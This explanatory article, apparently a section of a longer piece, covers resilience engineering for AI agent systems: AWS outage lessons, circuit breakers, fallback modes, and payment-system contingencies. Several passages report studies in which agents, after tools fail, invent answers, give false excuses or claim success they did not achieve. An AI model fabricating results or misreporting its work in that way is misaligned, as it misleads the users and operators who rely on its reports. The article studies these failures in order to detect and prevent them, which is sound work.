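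This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its results. The delays set off automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole set of data centres. The failover removed working machines, leaving some applications without enough capacity. When the engineers turned automatic failover off at 9:36 am, the healthy machines returned and the connection errors stopped.

A single missed heartbeat may well mean a broken machine, but when hundreds of machines fail their health checks together, the cause is more likely to be something they share, or the checks themselves. Amazon has promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. A coordination layer that reassigns tasks when agents stop responding needs a similar limit. For example, it might move at most a tenth of all tasks in ten minutes, and call a person if more than a tenth of agents stop responding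 in that time.

Credentials on some servers in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, expired during the outage, so its automation ordered replacement servers. EC2 could not start them, and groups of servers stayed unavailable while they waited for replacements. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 am but did not finish restoring the affected groups until 4:05 am on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault.

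Customers also had trouble reaching a person. Amazon's support site moved to another region as planned. It could bypass its account check if the check failed, but the check returned wrong answers instead, so the site locked out legitimate users until 2:40 am. Amazon Connect, which runs call centres for other companies, gave some callers busy tones or silence. A company whose agents escalated to people through Connect could have lost both that route and the agents' database on the same night.

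### Static stability and the danger of old information

The servers that kept running through the outage had what Amazon calls static stability, which means that a system keeps working on its last known good state when a service it depends on fails. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* divides a system into a control plane, which makes changes such as starting a server, and a data plane, which does the daily work. Each EC2 machine stores the network routes it needs, so traffic that was already flowing continues if the control plane fails, although the machine receives no updates.

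Static stability also requires spare capacity that is already running. A company that needs 20 agents for urgent work and spreads them evenly over three sites should run 30, so that 20 remain if one site fails. Starting ten more after the failure would be cheaper, but it relies on the control plane, which may be broken too. In October, a company relying on this plan could have waited most of the night and morning for new servers. With *k* sites, the extra capacity is 1/(*k* − 1) of the normal need, or 50% for three sites and 33% for four. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* also explains that adding sites reduces the cost.

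A service must also be able to recover without relying on systems that depend on it. AWS's *Static stability* warns against such circular dependencies. Howard said that other Amazon teams often keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team couldn't rely on its own database to repair itself, so it kept the lock in DNS. The team had missed a dependency of the same kind in the repair tools that needed a working Enactor.

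By 5:38 am Amazon had switched off DynamoDB's automatic DNS updates in every region, because the same race condition could have occurred in any of them. It deployed a fix to the first region on 24 October and to the last by 28 October. In the meantime, the old addresses stayed in use. This was safe because DynamoDB plans its capacity weeks or months ahead and seldom needs to add any quickly.

Network routes usually stay correct until somebody changes them, but the purchasing agents' own orders make their copies of the shared balance wrong. Outdated permissions can be more dangerous. A cut-off agent may miss the message that withdraws its authority or tells it to stop, just as a machine cut off from the EC2 control plane may miss a new security rule. A company therefore has to set an age limit for each type of information. An agent might rely on a supplier's address for a week and a price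 for a day, but on a shared balance only while it can reach the ledger or has a reserved share of the money.

### What Amazon advises for agents

Amazon's 2026 guidance for agent systems, the Agentic AI Lens, covers many of these problems. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends that agents finish work in progress during a brief control-plane outage instead of failing as soon as they lose contact. The coordination layer should save each workflow's state in storage that survives a restart, so that a job can resume where it stopped. A resumed job may still repeat a step that had already taken effect. The layer should also monitor agents' heartbeats and reassign the tasks of agents that stop responding.

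When only part of a system fails, operators should be able to switch off that part. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* suggests disabling one unreliable tool while the rest of the agent keeps working. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends giving each capability a series of fallbacks, from an alternative tool to a reduced service and finally a person. It also recommends that the agent tell users when quality has dropped.

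The guidance also limits retries, which multiply when several layers of a system each retry a failing call. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an older article for software engineers, describes five layers of services that each try a failing call three times, so one customer request produces 3⁵ = 243 calls to the database at the bottom. Agent systems can also retry at several layers. AWS's *Circuit Breaker* documentation for an AI document processor describes up to seven attempts at each call to a language model, inside a workflow that retries another eight times, which could mean 63 calls for a single failing step. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* therefore recommends one limit on retries within each run and another across all agents.

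Amazon sells most of the tools needed to follow this advice, including AgentCore to run agents, Step Functions to save workflows, CloudWatch to raise alarms and DynamoDB to hold shared state. The principles also apply to other companies' products, and a small company that built its own versions would probably have more outages. But when a system depends on one provider for all of these tools, a single failure can affect them all.

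### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service and occasionally tests whether it has recovered. Its states are usually named after those of an electrical circuit, so the breaker lets calls through when it is closed and blocks them when it is open. This is confusing beside "fail closed" and "fail open", where the words have nearly the opposite effect. The guidance instead calls the states normal, blocked and probing.

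AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example settings for a circuit breaker. The breaker moves from normal to blocked when 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or five calls in a row time out. After 30 seconds, it moves to probing and tests the service.

Suppose a purchasing agent sends the ledger one request after another and gives up on each after two seconds. The ledger stops responding at 10:00:00. The fifth timeout comes at 10:00:10, and the breaker blocks further calls. The agent's calls now fail immediately instead of after two seconds, and it can save or queue its draft order. At 10:00:40 the breaker lets one test call through. That call times out at 10:00:42, so the breaker blocks calls for another 30 seconds. If a later test succeeds, calls can resume. AWS's *Circuit Breaker* documentation describes an experimental software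 library with a stricter default of three successful tests in a row.

DynamoDB's addresses were missing for 157 minutes. An agent that retried every two seconds throughout would have made about 4,700 useless calls, and the circuit breaker would have cut them to about 300. This reduction matters most while the service is recovering.

If an agent makes only two calls in a minute, a single failure brings the failure rate to 50%, so the rule should also require a minimum number of calls. Detection time also depends on the timeout. Five consecutive 30-second timeouts take two and a half minutes, but very short timeouts can cause false alarms.

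Amazon's engineers have expressed doubts about circuit breakers. AWS says in the older article that they are hard to test and can add a lot of time to recovery. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, adds that they may make partial outages worse. If a ledger fails for half of its accounts, the 50% rule would block the healthy half too. AWS and Brooker both prefer a token bucket, which gives each program a small stock of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. Each retry uses one token and first attempts use none, so work for the healthy accounts continues and retries can't grow without limit.

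Agents can use the two methods together. A token bucket suits read-only requests, where an extra attempt does little harm. For payments, a breaker that stops new orders after repeated timeouts seems better, because each timeout may leave an order whose outcome nobody knows.

### The guidance applied to the night of the outage

Suppose the company with the $100,000 budget had run its two purchasing agents in Northern Virginia that night and kept its ledger in DynamoDB. The agents would probably have kept running but could not have read the ledger after 11:48 pm. Under Amazon's guidance, they would have finished the quotes they were working on, and their circuit breakers would have stopped most calls to the ledger within seconds or minutes. Durable state would have let them resume without starting again, but any state stored in DynamoDB would have been unavailable until the database recovered.

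The breakers might have failed as well. AWS advises that every agent should be able to read the breakers' state from a fast shared store, and it suggests DynamoDB as one option for the store that tracks retries across agents. The experimental library also uses DynamoDB by default. If the library cannot read the store, it treats the breaker as closed and lets calls through. This is reasonable for a device that only reduces load, and AWS argues that a breaker should never cause an outage itself. But during the October outage, when every agent needed its breaker, the library would have let the calls through. Keeping a local copy of the breaker's state on each machine would avoid the problem but would require more test calls.

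A copy of the ledger in another region would have stayed available, since DynamoDB customers who had such copies could still read and write there. However, changes passed slowly between those copies and the one in Virginia until 2:32 am. A purchasing agent could have read a balance from the other region that left out an order recorded just before the failure. So the copy keeps the agents working but does not guarantee that they stay within the budget.

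One of Amazon's suggestions could have caused the overspend. AWS recommends falling back to a single agent with reduced abilities when coordination between agents fails. This works if everyone has agreed beforehand which agent that is. Otherwise, if the two agents lose contact and both start working alone, each may send its $60,000 order.

The guidance also does not define "brief". Finishing a ten-minute task is sensible, but EC2 took 14 hours to return to normal. The advice about work in progress also does not distinguish between finishing a draft and sending an order, so the company has to decide for each type of action whether an agent may finish it.

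AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written procedures for people to take over manually, with clear triggers such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete loss of the agent infrastructure for five minutes. If the agents had failed completely at 11:48 pm, the five-minute trigger would have alerted staff at 11:53, well before Amazon's engineers found the cause. The 15-minute trigger would have followed at 12:03 am. But agents that kept drafting while their orders waited might have reported few errors, in which case neither trigger would have fired. A limit on the number or age of waiting orders would catch that case.

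A runbook also has to be available during an outage. AWS warns against keeping it in a wiki that depends on the failing system, and recommends offline copies for the staff on call. In October, some customers could not sign in to Amazon's management website until 1:25 am, and Slack and Zoom were impaired, so staff might not have been able to reach one another through their usual channels. The offline copy should therefore include suppliers' and colleagues' phone numbers and a recent list of orders. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out, and recommends a discussion exercise every quarter and a full drill twice a year.

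Deciding when to return to automatic operation is harder. AWS says the runbook should contain criteria for this, but its guidance gives no example. DynamoDB worked again from 2:40 am, and a successful test call would have closed a circuit breaker within a minute or so. But at 7:04 am, failing load balancer health checks caused new problems for Lambda and Amazon Connect. A company that restarted all its agents at 2:40 might have had to stop them again about four and a half hours later. It would have been safer to resume read-only work first, then check the queued orders against the ledger, and then send a few at a time with a person watching.

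Amazon generally favours automation. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* ranks companies on five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, people start a degraded mode by hand, if at all, and at the fourth it starts automatically. Automation is a good aim for reactions that reduce what agents may do, because a false alarm then causes only some delay. It is riskier for reactions that replace servers, move traffic or reassign tasks. Such reactions spread the damage in October, and the engineers had to switch one of them off by hand.

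## A telescope and a personal assistant that lose their models or tools

Amazon favours degraded modes that start automatically, and a solar telescope at Ganyu, on China's east coast, has one. A group of AI agents has helped to run the telescope since April 2026. When the agents lose contact with their language model, software hands control to a simpler system. The arrangement looks orderly as *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it. A personal assistant that ran on one Mac during the same spring has a less orderly record. Its errors often reached its owner as believable text or did not reach the owner at all.

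### Four levels of control

The telescope photographs the Sun at four wavelengths to watch for flares and other space weather. Three agents check the images for wind blur, clouds near the Sun, and active regions that may flare. A decision engine uses a large language model on remote servers to weigh their advice and choose what to observe. If that model becomes unreachable, the telescope can fall back through three lower levels of operation.

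| Level | What chooses the observations | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The remote language model | Reasoned advice from all three agents, instructions in plain language, rapid imaging of flares |
| 1 | A smaller language model at the station | The three agents send data summaries within 100 milliseconds, without a model's interpretation |
| 2 | The older rule-based scheduler | Routine observation, with no flare detection and only "clear" or "cloudy" for weather |
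| 3 | A person | Manual observation |

Tong and colleagues had not benchmarked the local model at Level 1, because the station lacked the hardware to run it. This gap matters because they plan to cut the telescope off from outside networks for routine operation, which would make the local model, now a fallback, the only one in use.

Level 2 has the best record of the automatic levels, because the old scheduler ran the telescope for two and a half years. Tong and colleagues argue that the new system can therefore never be less capable than the old one, which seems too strong. Software, electronic and mechanical limits check every command and should stop a setting that would damage the instrument, but a safe command can still be a poor choice, and the telescope could miss useful data that the old rules would have collected. Most of the tests replayed archived images, so they provide little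 evidence of how well the telescope observes during a real outage.

### False alarms and flipping between modes

A monitoring program checks whether the remote model responds. If three checks in a row fail, each after a 5-second timeout, the program moves the telescope to Level 1. The whole switch takes less than a minute. One successful call restores Level 0.

Requiring three failures protects the telescope from a stray lost message. Suppose the program runs one round of checks a minute, and each check has a 5% chance of failing even though the model works. If the failures are independent, the chance that three in a row fail is

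0.05³ = 0.000125.

That is one round in 8,000, or a false alarm about every 5.6 days. With two checks, false alarms would come about every 6.7 hours, and with four, about every 111 days. Each extra check adds five seconds of waiting, which seems worthwhile.

Unfortunately, the failures are unlikely to be independent. Checks a few seconds apart use the same network link and the same server, so whatever made one fail will often make the next one fail too. Suppose instead that the link is congested 10% of the time, that half of all checks fail during congestion, and that none fail otherwise. The average failure rate is still 5%, but the chance of three failures in a row is now

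0.10 × 0.5³ = 0.0125.

The telescope would step down about every 80 minutes, a hundred times as often as first estimated. In the worst case, where one failure guarantees the next two, it would step down every 20 minutes. An operator should count how often three failures occur in a row instead of cubing the average failure rate.

The 5-second timeout may also be too short. In normal operation, the telescope can take up to five seconds to carry out a plain-language instruction, including the model's reply. If a check requires a similar reply, a model that is slow but still working could fail it.

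The rule for returning to Level 0 is a more obvious weakness. During the congestion in the example, the telescope would stay at Level 0 for eight minutes on average before three checks failed together. If the program then made one check a minute, it would wait two minutes on average for one to succeed. Control would switch about 12 times an hour, possibly in the middle of a flare.

The usual remedy is to make returning harder than leaving. If each check succeeds with probability *q*, the average number of checks before *n* successes in a row is

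(1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (*q*<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *q*)).

With *q* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, this gives 62 checks. The telescope would stay at Level 1 for about an hour, by which time the congestion may have passed. After a real repair, when every check succeeds, it would return in five minutes instead of one. Circuit breakers that wait for several successful tests use the same idea. The extra four minutes matter less if the local model performs well, which is another reason to benchmark it.

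None of these adjustments would help if the remote model responded promptly to every check but gave bad advice, because the monitor tests only whether the model responds.

### Errors that reached the owner as news

The personal assistant had far more checks than the telescope's monitor, but it still failed for days while all of them passed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the assistant, which Wu built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs with models from eight providers, and sends Wu digests and replies over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu documented 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026 during which every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

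Wu sorts the incidents into five categories by how the error escaped notice:

- In eight, somebody had skipped a step in setting up a job, or the diagnostic tools were themselves blocked.
- In five, software discarded an error or removed the part of the message that explained it.
- In four, the code relied on a wrong assumption about its inputs or where its files were.
- In four, the system turned an error or misplaced information into believable text.
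- In one, the operating system behaved differently from the one used for development.

In the most striking case, a character that the software could not encode cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that carried the job's results, so the job stored it as if it were a finding from Wu's notes. Another model call, meant to find patterns across the notes, then produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no such crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest. The repair Wu considers most important was a three-character change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

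In another case, the assistant saved a system alert in its chat history as if it were an ordinary message. Because of this, when Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions for giving a background program access to the whole disk. Following them would have weakened the computer's security.

This kind of failure doesn't require a language model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the job's degraded mode, a simple filter, sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The status file still recorded that a model had written the review, and the result looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

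Fallbacks can also run out. The evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main provider had failed often enough to trip its circuit breaker, and daytime jobs had then used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup's reply included the reason, but three layers of software each passed on less of it. A company that relies on a backup model should reserve part of its capacity for urgent work, or routine jobs may use it all.

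Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the problems by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that a digest was shallow or missing. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, though this is partly due to how Wu chose the cases, since an error that a test caught would never have become a silent incident. A more informative review of 15 incidents found that the automatic audit in place beforehand could have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the audit would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

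The study still covers only one system, run by one operator on one computer. Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically, and a less attentive owner would probably have found fewer problems, or found them later. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents without an independent check. The study also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days. The percentages may not apply to other systems, but the individual chains of events are persuasive because Wu published a full account of each.

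### What models report when a tool fails

In a controlled test, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made tools fail in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents invented an answer and stated it as fact 17.3% of the time. The rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

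How often agents invented an answer depended more on the type of failure than on the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents invented an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents invented an answer in 15.3% of runs, and in most of the others they admitted that they could not finish.

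To check that the content of the reply caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it explicitly refused. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call no more than once in 91% of runs, so the invented answers did not generally follow many failed retries. The agents usually gave no sign of having noticed a problem.

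Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They forced the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value, then counted invented values and false excuses, such as a made-up policy against giving the answer. The combined rate was 14.1% overall. It was zero when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

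Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents notice faults. Six models worked through 24 tasks in which a tool might time out, disappear, reject a renamed setting or return a plausible wrong value. Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials but wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance.

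| Test and measure | Tool reports a failure | Tool returns bad data as if it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues: invented answer | 15.3% (permission denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |
| Sethi and colleagues: invented value or false excuse | 0% | 3.5% to 45.3%, depending on the fault |
| Kraishan: failure not treated as a problem | 8.7% | 41.2% |

The three tests measure different things, but their results point in the same direction. The results for explicit errors probably differ because the tasks did. Sethi and colleagues gave the model one tool and asked for one value, so once the tool returned an error, the model could do little except report it. The agents in the test by Kaynar and colleagues had eight tools and several steps to complete, so they had more ways to work around an error and get the answer wrong.

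A tool may also be missing altogether. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that uses a separate predictive model to recommend settings for printing metal parts with a laser. When the agent had a neutral prompt and no model connected, 90% of its answers to 505 requests for the model's output still gave predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings. None mentioned that the model was unavailable. Only 5% attributed the numbers to a model or database. Many of the rest may therefore have been general estimates, but an engineer who had asked for the model's output would have had no way to know that.

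The software around a model sometimes contributes to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models in one set of runs. No tool was called in 469 of the commercial models' runs in that set. In 462 of these, the model wrote both its tool request and its final answer in a single output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run. Stopping the model's output after each request would prevent this, because the model could not write its answer until the tool had returned a result.

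Most of the models in these tests were small, cheap or more than a year old, and the best current models may do better. But even DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable agent in the test by Kaynar and colleagues, invented answers in 27.2% of runs with partial data. The frontier agents Li tested also usually reported success after duplicating an action.

### Asking the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value, which lowered the rate of invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction helped most when the tool had returned an explicit error. It can't help an agent that doesn't notice that data is missing, and when the tool returned partial data, the rate rose from 38% to 40%.

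Kraishan told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected, but this barely changed how often they detected wrong values. Models that reason at length before acting had a failure detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than ordinary models from the same families. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, invented answers rose to 25.6%. Some reasoning therefore seems useful, but more of it does not necessarily make a model safer.

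A more specific instruction worked much better. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. This cut invented values and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.87%. When they told the model to verify the result but gave it no way to declare failure, the rate was still 4.5% or more. They also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

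Every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A company would also need to test the instruction on good data, because an agent that rejects working tools can also interrupt service.

How software presents an error to the model can also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open models on errors such as a dropped connection, where the right response was to repeat the call. When the error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new message that described the error and what to do about it. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points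 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include wrong values returned with no error reported.

### Agents that keep answering but get worse

If a model can't be relied on to notice bad input, other agents might catch the errors in its output. Engineers call it a gray failure when a component keeps sending heartbeat signals while its work gets worse. In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network of agents that review one another's work to find such failures.

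In the main experiment, six agents answered questions on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. Each question needed two abilities, and no agent had both. After 252 questions, Chen and colleagues replaced the model behind two of the agents with a far weaker one, without changing how those agents communicated. The six agents then answered another 252.

MeshHeal checks each output before anyone uses it and tracks each agent's performance over time. For the first check, a neighbour with the same ability scores the output three times from 0 to 1. If the middle score is 0.40 or less, or the scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the output and can replace it, which protects the answer to the current question. To track performance, the system compares each agent's recent scores with those of healthy neighbours on similar work. An agent that keeps falling short moves from normal to watched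 status, where two reviewers examine everything it produces, and then to isolated status, where it receives no ordinary work.

Chen and colleagues compared MeshHeal with five other ways of organising the agents.

| System | Approach | Accuracy before | Accuracy with two weak agents | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | Peer review and isolation | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | Parallel plans and a vote | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
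| SAC | Three teams filter and combine answers | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | Routing by reputation | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | Routing by past results | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | One central manager | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

The small rise in MeshHeal's accuracy is within normal variation. Its main advantage over Symphony is that it used less than half as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. In a longer test where the weak agents later recovered, MeshHeal was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than Symphony but again used less than half the tokens. One of AutoGen's two weakened agents was its manager, so its collapse mainly shows how much damage a bad coordinator can do.

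In the longer test, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after an average of 8 and 12 questions, but took about 45 questions after the repair to return them to normal. An isolated agent becomes eligible for a trial question after every ten questions, and must pass through the watched state before it returns to normal. The telescope returns to normal after one success, which is probably too fast, but 45 questions is a long time to leave a healthy agent idle. The better setting depends on how much spare capacity the system has and how much harm a bad answer does.

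Comparing agents with their neighbours also reduced false alarms. In a test with a different pair of models, a fixed minimum score isolated all four healthy agents. A standard statistical method that adds up shortfalls over time isolated two of the four, and with another pair of models it missed one of the two weak agents. MeshHeal's comparison found both weak agents each time and isolated no healthy ones.

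But the comparison relies on healthy neighbours. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can all fail on the same inputs. If every agent uses one provider's model and that model gets worse, their scores may all fall by the same amount. The gap between an agent and its neighbours then stays near zero, and the reviewers are no better than the agents they review. The MeshHeal experiments weakened only a third of the agents. A company could regularly test its agents on questions with known answers, marked by ordinary code, so that the standard of comparison doesn't get worse along with the model.

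### Letting ordinary code set the mode

These results suggest that software should turn as many hidden failures as possible into explicit ones before the model reads them. For example, when a purchasing agent requests recent orders from the ledger, the reply could include the expected number of entries. If that number is eight and only four entries arrive, the software can mark the reply as failed. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion but have not tested it. It would not catch a single wrong price that looks normal, so expensive orders would still need a second source.

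Tool interfaces already have a place for such a status. Woo and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has an error flag. They also cite an audit in which such fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy. The purchasing agent needs both, so "Ledger unreachable since 14:07, orders suspended, drafting allowed" would help it more than the error code "502".

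Checking the agent's finished answer is a useful but weaker second defence. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compares the values in an answer with what the tools returned and sends doubtful answers back for revision. They also had a stronger model watch the agent's steps. The two together cut invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. They helped much less with partial data, where the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half of the rows matches the rows the agent received. *AgentAM* tried a guard that looks for signs of invented tool output in the text, but it blocked only 12% of the answers with the neutral prompt. It would be simpler to block such answers whenever the software detects that the predictive model is disconnected.

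The decision to enter or leave a degraded mode should also stay outside the language model, because an agent can change modes by accident. In one of Wu's incidents, the agent did this by saving notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the framework reserves as a control. Any text in that file instructs the model to send a short acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and another program removes those acknowledgements from outgoing messages. As a result, Wu received no replies for 13 hours. Wu has since blocked the agent from writing to the file.

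For the purchasing agents, a small separate program could check the ledger and store the current mode where no agent can change it. During an outage, the program would remove the agents' ability to send orders instead of asking them not to. It would also label everything people receive with the mode, for example "Draft based on the 14:05 balance", so that a manager would know something had failed and could judge whether to trust the draft.

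Ordinary code can report a false status too, as Wu's weekly review did. The program should record what happened, such as which model answered and when, instead of what was supposed to happen. Wu also found that 67 of the assistant's automatic checks had been running empty instructions for months and passing every time. Wu noticed this only after deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check didn't react. A company can test its mode switch the same way by disconnecting the ledger on a quiet afternoon and watching what the agents do.

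Warnings need a route that does not depend on the failed service. When the assistant's message gateway went down for nine hours, a quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. Another program logged the failure without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu now sends warnings about the gateway through a separate channel.

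## Card payments and bank settlement while a central system is down

Blocking the purchasing agents from sending orders during an outage protects the budget, but also stops purchases the company could easily have afforded. Payment companies have made this trade-off for decades. During an outage, card networks let many purchases go ahead without approval from the customer's bank, up to a limit. The European Central Bank (ECB) delays most large transfers between banks, and people enter the urgent ones by hand.

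### How a card purchase goes through without the bank

Normally a shop's terminal sends each purchase to the card issuer, the customer's bank, for approval. The request goes through the acquirer, a company that handles card payments for the shop, and then through a card network such as Visa.

If the request reaches the network but the issuer does not answer in time, Visa can answer in its place, which is called stand-in processing. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, Visa has traditionally used preset rules to approve or decline these purchases. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* explains that each issuer chooses its own limits, such as the number of transactions, and that the process takes milliseconds.

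Stand-in processing cannot help a shop that has lost its own connection, because the payment request never leaves the shop. The chip on the customer's card can still approve the purchase if the amount is within a limit stored on the chip. The terminal saves the payment and sends it to the acquirer when the connection returns.

Neither method checks the account balance, so the account may turn out to be empty after the customer has left with the goods. After a stand-in approval, the issuer normally bears that loss, because the network approved the payment on its behalf and within the issuer's limits. For an offline purchase, who bears the loss depends on the floor limit, the largest amount that a shop may accept offline at the issuer's risk. A shop that accepts more is normally risking its own money.

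### Sweden's offline purchases of food, medicine and fuel

Swedes rarely use cash, so a long data outage could leave many of them unable to buy food. In October 2025 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers that people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during disruptions of up to seven days. The scheme started as planned on 1 July 2026, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). It covers most Visa and Mastercard cards held by adults from seven issuers. It covers fuel only at staffed petrol stations, and customers need the physical card and its PIN, so contactless payments do not work.

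The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes a floor limit of at least 2,000 kronor (roughly €200) per purchase and a limit on each card's total offline spending. The second limit should cover at least a household's essential purchases for one week. An online approval resets the spending total. The Riksbank agrees on the exact figure with each issuer.

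Suppose a card has an offline total of 3,000 kronor. Its owner buys groceries for 1,200 and fuel for 900, which leaves 900. The chip then declines a 1,000-kronor purchase at the pharmacy, although that is well below the floor limit. If the pharmacy's terminal still has a connection, the bank can approve the purchase online, and the offline total resets to 3,000. Terminals must try to reach the bank first, which keeps customers from using the offline method when they know their account is empty.

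The chip counts only what its own card has spent. If a couple has two cards on one empty account, they can still spend 3,000 kronor on each card, and the bank could lose 6,000. An offline limit is therefore a small loan, so the agreement excludes people under 18 and customers to whom a bank would not grant an overdraft.

Shops have to be able to store offline card payments for seven days. Until the terminal sends them, its memory may hold the only record the shop can use to claim the money, so a broken terminal could cost the shop a week's card sales. An agent's queue of unsent orders should also be protected against loss.

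### The T2 outage of 27 February 2025

The ECB and four national central banks run T2, which settles payments between banks, and T2S, which settles trades in securities such as shares and bonds. On 27 February 2025, T2S slowed down and then stopped from 8:07 am, and T2 followed at 10:15 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). A storage component had failed at the same time as the mechanism that should have taken over from it. The manufacturer considered this combination unprecedented, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*.

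Staff first suspected a database error, so they were reluctant to switch to the backup site. The ECB's *Infoguide R2026.JUN* (2026) explains that two sites in the same region hold identical data, because a write is complete only when both have recorded it. This prevents lost payments, but it would also copy a faulty record to the backup. Staff searched transactions for the suspected error while the system was offline.

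T2's operators found the broken hardware only in the afternoon, according to Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). They began moving to the backup shortly before 4 pm, finished at 5:15 and resumed settlement at 6. T2 was therefore down for nearly eight hours, and the move to the backup began more than five hours into the outage. The ECB's annual report gives ten hours for T2 and eight for T2S, but the starting times show that the two figures are swapped.

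Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that the ECB told banks to keep queueing their payments. At 11:30 am it opened a contingency system, ECONS II, for critical payments, including those involving foreign currencies and margin calls (demands for cash to cover possible trading losses). ECONS II runs on separate equipment in a different region, and according to the ECB's *T2 business continuity management*, a central bank must agree to each payment. Bank staff have to type the payments in. A few dozen went through that day, compared with the hundreds of thousands that T2 and T2S normally handle in a day.

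ECONS II is deliberately small. Older ECB slides describe combining a simple contingency system with a later closing time as a middle option between doing nothing and building a second full settlement system, which would cost far more. There is a reasonable case for this choice, even though some people's salaries were late. A card issuer can absorb a bad purchase of 2,000 kronor, but few institutions could absorb a bad transfer of a billion euros, so an automatic allowance for every bank would be dangerous.

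The contingency accounts also start at zero, so a bank can't spend the same balance in both systems. Before it can pay anything, a bank needs money from another source or collateral to pledge, meaning securities that back a loan from the central bank. On 27 February the T2S failure made collateral harder to move, which delayed some of these preparations. An emergency budget for agents would have the same flaw if they needed the broken ledger to access it.

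### Payments that could wait until they couldn't

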